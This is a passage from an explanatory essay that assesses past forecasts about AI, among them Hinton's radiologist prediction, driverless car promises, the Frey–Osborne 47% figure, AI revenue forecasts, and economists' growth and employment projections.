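In October 2026 Todd compared how groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". He suggests that someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's 90% prediction, if read as being about Anthropic, took exactly 18 months to come true.

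This is a useful correction to the view that company leaders only produce hype. But the groups weren't answering the same questions. Experts and superforecasters gave numbers for tests chosen by someone else, while Todd had to pick which of the leaders' remarks to count. The period also favored optimists, because when progress is faster than most people expect, those who always predict fast progress will have the more accurate forecasts, even without special knowledge. Kokotajlo, who mostly sides with the optimists, told Collier that Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now.

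Company leaders have the advantage of seeing their models before anyone else, but they also gain from predicting success. Anthropic sells the coding tool whose progress Amodei was predicting, and a confident forecast helps to attract customers, investors and staff. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a prediction comes from the unreleased model and how much from the wish to sell. Todd's allowance of up to three times the stated delay is a rough way to correct for this, but it works only for short predictions. For a longer one, such as Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI in nearly two years, it gives any date from early 2027 to the autumn of 2030.

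Selective memory makes the problem worse. Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic's Labs team, recalls that "people thought it was crazy" when Amodei made the coding prediction, and presents it as having come true, while critics keep quoting its six-month deadline. Both sides could settle more of these disputes if leaders published dated predictions with probabilities, as some forecasters do.

### Sixty-nine forecasts from the *State of AI Report*

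The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, comes close to such a list. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition includes a grade for each one. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. The forecasters grade themselves, but they publish a reason for each verdict and never change the original wording.

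The predictions come without probabilities, so it is hard to say how good a 48% success rate is. Most are about unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and someone who said "no" to all 69 would have been right 36 times. The record is impressive only if other people thought these events unlikely.

Many of the missed predictions came true later than forecast. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It did by 2022, but they had already marked the prediction as a miss. Their record would look much better if they had graded only the direction of events and ignored the timing, as a forecaster's admirers tend to do.

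Predictions about what AI companies would do scored highest, at 75% with half credit, and those about research scored 63%. Predictions about geopolitics and investment each scored only 38%. Each of those two groups had just four predictions, and the six on policy scored 67%, so the results are weak support for the idea that politics is harder to predict than technology.

### Will technical forecasting matter less?

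Cleo Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that this difference between technology and politics is about to matter more. In Nardo's view, people such as Kokotajlo earned their reputations when the future of AI depended mainly on technical progress, and a forecaster could do well by taking a steady trend on a graph seriously when others thought it sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects more to depend on politics, the economy and culture from now on. Graphs of test scores can't answer questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate, how the public will respond to an accident, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

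The two scenarios' records support the first half of the argument. *AI 2027* was roughly right about coding and wrong about China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies still compete with each other. Kokotajlo would object that, if anything, he has underestimated how fast people would take up AI. But user numbers are more like a technical trend than government decisions are, so his success there doesn't help much in answering Nardo's questions.

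Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 story, with wide ranges of dates and two endings, although its authors were looking less far ahead and put in far more work. Nardo thinks this is because they could not predict the political response. The later story may also be less precise because it covers larger changes. As Kokotajlo says, the first went from text predictors to agents, while the second continues through new kinds of AI to superintelligence.

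If Nardo is right, people with a record of forecasting political questions are the obvious ones to ask about the next few years. Tetlock's superforecasters have such a record for horizons of up to about a year. But they were among the slowest to see how fast AI was improving, and a forecast of how governments will respond to AI depends partly on a forecast of AI's progress.

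## Forecasts of AI's effects on work, medicine, transport and business

Someone can correctly forecast what AI will be able to do and still misjudge how much difference it will make. A hospital has to buy the system, a regulator has to allow it, and someone has to pay when it makes a mistake. Researchers, carmakers and economists have been forecasting AI's effects since at least 2013, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Forecasts that AI would soon take over a particular job have mostly been much too early, while recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been far too low.

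### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The ten-year deadline passed in late 2026.

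The number of American radiologists has grown since then. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives 38,306 for 2022, up 12% since 2010. Counts of radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, are slightly lower for 2023. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* gives 37,482, and Imaging Technology News (2024) gives 36,024, up 17% since 2014. Hospitals want more radiologists. There were 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026, and average pay had reached $571,000 in 2025.

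If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice and stopped offering radiology training places in 2017, they would now be short of more than 5,000 radiologists, or about one in seven. They offered roughly 1,100 places a year in 2010 and 1,449 by 2025. Training takes at least five years, so about five year-groups would be missing by now.

AI has nevertheless become common in radiology. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by early 2026 were for radiology. These radiology devices draft reports, move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and mark possible tumours or bleeds. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

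In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and an AI system to interpret most scans together.

Gans, an economist who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the first subject but not on how hospitals work. Gans recalls that the argument seemed compelling and that neither of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

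The advice about training was wrong, but the prediction about reading scans was partly right, since some systems match or beat radiologists at particular tasks. There is still little evidence from real patients. Researchers have registered prospective trials for only 0.3% of FDA-cleared radiology tools, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

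### From a good test score to a changed job

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, writes that the tools had so little effect on employment partly because they work less well outside the conditions in which their makers tested them. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at another hospital, where the scanners and patients are different. Most models also look for only one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a normal day.

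Doctors may also use a good tool badly. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, after trials in which doctors did better with the software than without it. By 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American breast screenings. But researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those using the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. In a separate experiment, doctors who saw the software's marks caught barely half of the cancers, while doctors who didn't see them caught 68%. Many seem to have taken an unmarked X-ray as a sign that the patient was healthy. A hospital therefore has to reorganise how its doctors work as well as install the software.

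Regulation adds to the delay. The FDA asks much more of a system that reads scans alone than of one that assists a doctor, and a company that retrains its model must apply for approval again. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. This weakens the financial case for the software, because the hospital still has to pay the radiologist.

Many American malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, since one fault could harm thousands of patients. To get around this, the maker of IDx-DR, a system that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, promised to accept liability for the system's mistakes, provided clinics follow the instructions on the label.

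Even without these obstacles, faster scan-reading might not reduce the number of radiologists. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, the same work would take 82% as long, so each radiologist could handle about 22% more patients. If AI did all the reading, each could handle 56% more. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up the whole gain from halving the reading time.

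Demand for medical scans can grow substantially, partly because faster service creates it. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, doctors got results in about half the time and began ordering scans they would once have thought too slow to be useful. Scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper or faster and people use so much more of it that total spending or effort rises.

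This argument is weaker for radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans. If a radiologist spends 90% of the day reading scans, AI that did all of the reading would let them handle ten times as many patients, and demand is unlikely to grow tenfold. The 36% figure is also from before remote work became common.

Companies have automated quickly where they can avoid most of these steps. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of the moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Moderation doesn't require a medical licence or malpractice insurance, and the company that builds the software also decides how to use it.

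### Driverless cars by 2020

Carmakers and technology companies made their best-known promises about driverless cars between 2013 and 2019.

| Company and year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | None by 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company in 2022 |
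| Lyft, 2016 | Most of its rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Almost none |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022; General Motors stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 3,600 cars in its ten largest areas in September 2026 |
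| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | A small service from 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Whether driverless cars arrived by 2020 depends on how common they had to be. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast of military technology as correct if a working system existed. By that rule, a prediction of driverless taxis by 2020 would be correct, but a city planner who had expected them to be common by then would have been badly wrong.

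Analysts' definitions mattered just as much. In 2015 the research service BI Intelligence forecast ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, but it counted cars that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited help from the driver. Carmakers sold millions of cars with such features, so the forecast may have been about right, although most readers of the headline would have pictured cars that needed no driver.

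Waymo's driverless taxi service has grown quickly in the past two years. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October the company announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Other companies, including Baidu in China, also run driverless taxis.

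The service is still much smaller than Waymo had planned. It gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) and had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Each car therefore makes about 24 trips a day, compared with the 50 implied by the 2018 plan. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover about two miles of driving. Waymo saves the driver's wage, but it still needs cheap cars and enough customers near each one.

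Safety and regulation slowed the industry too. A car that handles ordinary traffic perfectly can still fail in a situation it meets once in a million miles, and companies have to test their cars over a great many miles to find such situations. In October 2023 one of General Motors' driverless cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis 14 months later. A single accident can therefore delay a company's plans by years, and a forecast based on average driving quality would not account for this.

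Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts expect driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. This forecast is easier to score than the old promises because it specifies a country, a year and a share of trips.

### The 47% of jobs at high risk

In September 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, the source of the claim that 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still describes Frey and Osborne's framework as the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to automation.

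Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in a US government database. At a workshop, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 of these as automatable or not, based on their tasks. Frey and Osborne described every occupation by nine characteristics that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model relating these characteristics to the 70 labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. They called occupations above 70% "high risk", and these contained 47% of American jobs.

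The 47% figure is the share of people who worked in occupations that the program rated as probably automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Newspapers often left this out. The probabilities also depend on the judgements made about the 70 occupations, and nobody knew whether those were right.

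Another problem is that people with the same occupation do different work. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Most people in the "high risk" occupations did at least some work that seemed hard to automate.

The first of the two decades in Frey and Osborne's forecast has passed. The table compares their probabilities for five well-known occupations with approximate employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

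| Occupation | Probability of automation | Jobs in 2013 | Jobs in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 230,000 | 80,000 |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Shop salespeople | 92% | 4.5 million | 3.7 million |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 79% | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |

Total American employment rose by about 15% over the same decade, so cashiers became a smaller share of the workforce even though their number hardly changed. Telemarketing shrank sharply, though people who stopped answering unknown numbers may have contributed as much as software did. Online shopping probably explains much of the fall in shop jobs. The number of accountants and truck drivers grew faster than total employment.

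Five occupations are too few to draw a conclusion from, but a broader study had similar results. In 2021 Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a related measure of risk in 21 countries. They found that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones. The measure was therefore somewhat useful for predicting which jobs would grow more slowly, but anyone who expected the high-risk jobs to disappear within ten years was wrong.

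Frey and Osborne's list of safe jobs may turn out to be their bigger mistake. They put the chance of automation at about 4% for software developers and writers and 5% for mathematicians, because these jobs require originality. AI now writes a large share of software and has proved hundreds of new theorems, but it can't wait tables, a job they gave a 94% chance of automation. They were forecasting which tasks would be hard to automate, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake about computing and mathematics. Being wrong about the tasks doesn't show that Frey and Osborne were wrong about the jobs, though, since people still work as programmers and mathematicians.

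### Revenue, public concern and use at work

In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked respondents about business and public opinion as well as test scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey form listed the three companies' latest revenue as $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. A respondent who started from the form's figure and forecast $16 billion expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have removed two-fifths of the error. The rest came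 from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. Many respondents who explained their answers had expected revenue to double or triple, and Epoch AI comments that even this unusually optimistic group had expected too little.

Later forecasts of revenue were also too low. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns only $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may instead turn out too high.

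AI companies can grow this fast partly because most of their customers face few of the obstacles that hospitals do. A programmer can subscribe to a coding tool and use it the same day without a regulator's approval. This helps explain why forecasters were too optimistic about radiology and too pessimistic about revenue. But revenue measures only what customers pay for AI, which may not yet have made them more productive.

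Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. Some respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to attract much more attention. The measure is also crude. The Gallup poll behind it usually surveys about 1,000 people a month, so 0.6% is about six people. It can also miss people who are very worried about AI but name the cost of living as the country's main problem.

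LEAP's question about AI at work shows how a bad starting figure can hide a forecasting error. The organisers told panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of work in November 2024. Most panellists expected the share to reach about 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. That result alone suggests they underestimated how fast people would adopt AI, but the economists who produced the 2% figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

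| | Starting share | Share at the end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What panellists expected | 2% | 4% | Doubling |
| Revised figures | 4.1% | 5.7% | About 40% |

If the midpoint is right, the panellists' forecast was too low, but they had expected AI use to grow faster than it did. The starting range is too wide for anyone to be sure. The same uncertainty affects the panel's median forecast that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The share will reach about 30% by then if it keeps growing by 40% a year, but only 14% if it keeps rising by 1.6 percentage points a year.

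### Growth and employment

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030. Official and private forecasters typically expect about 2%, but growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the median economist expected the growth rate to barely change.

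The economists gave this answer even though they expected AI to keep improving. On average, they gave a 61% chance to "moderate" or "rapid" progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If progress is rapid |
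|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in output per hour, 2030 | 2% | 3.2% |

The figures for output per hour come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. His forecast runs to 2030, so its accuracy is not yet known.

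Even people who agree about how good AI will become disagree about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about these economic effects explains most of the differences between experts' long-range forecasts. Optimists expect AI to speed up research, which would lead to better AI and more growth. Sceptics expect slow adoption and think the parts of the economy AI can't improve will limit overall growth. Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

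Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents who are alike in both. The economists also answered before AI began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026, and some may have since changed their minds about the rapid scenario.

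So far the American data look more like the economists' overall forecast than their rapid scenario. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year, which was at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but one quarter is a poor guide to a five-year average. Some of that growth also came from building data centres, which adds to output even if using them makes no one more productive.

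Any early effect of AI on employment is most likely to appear among young workers, because AI can do many of the simpler tasks that employers give beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19%, but found no widespread loss of jobs.

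It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies cut back on hiring at about the same time. To separate the causes, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard checked whether Danish companies that used more AI hired fewer young people. They found a similar fall in young people's employment, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether a company had adopted AI.

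Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI, although total employment had not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a wider cause.

LEAP's experts expect hiring of beginners to remain weak at large technology companies. People with no more than a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 companies in 2023 but only about 7% when the panel answered in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects the share to stay near that level through 2040. Some panellists blamed AI and others blamed the economy. If the share recovers with the economy while AI keeps improving, that would be evidence against the AI explanation.
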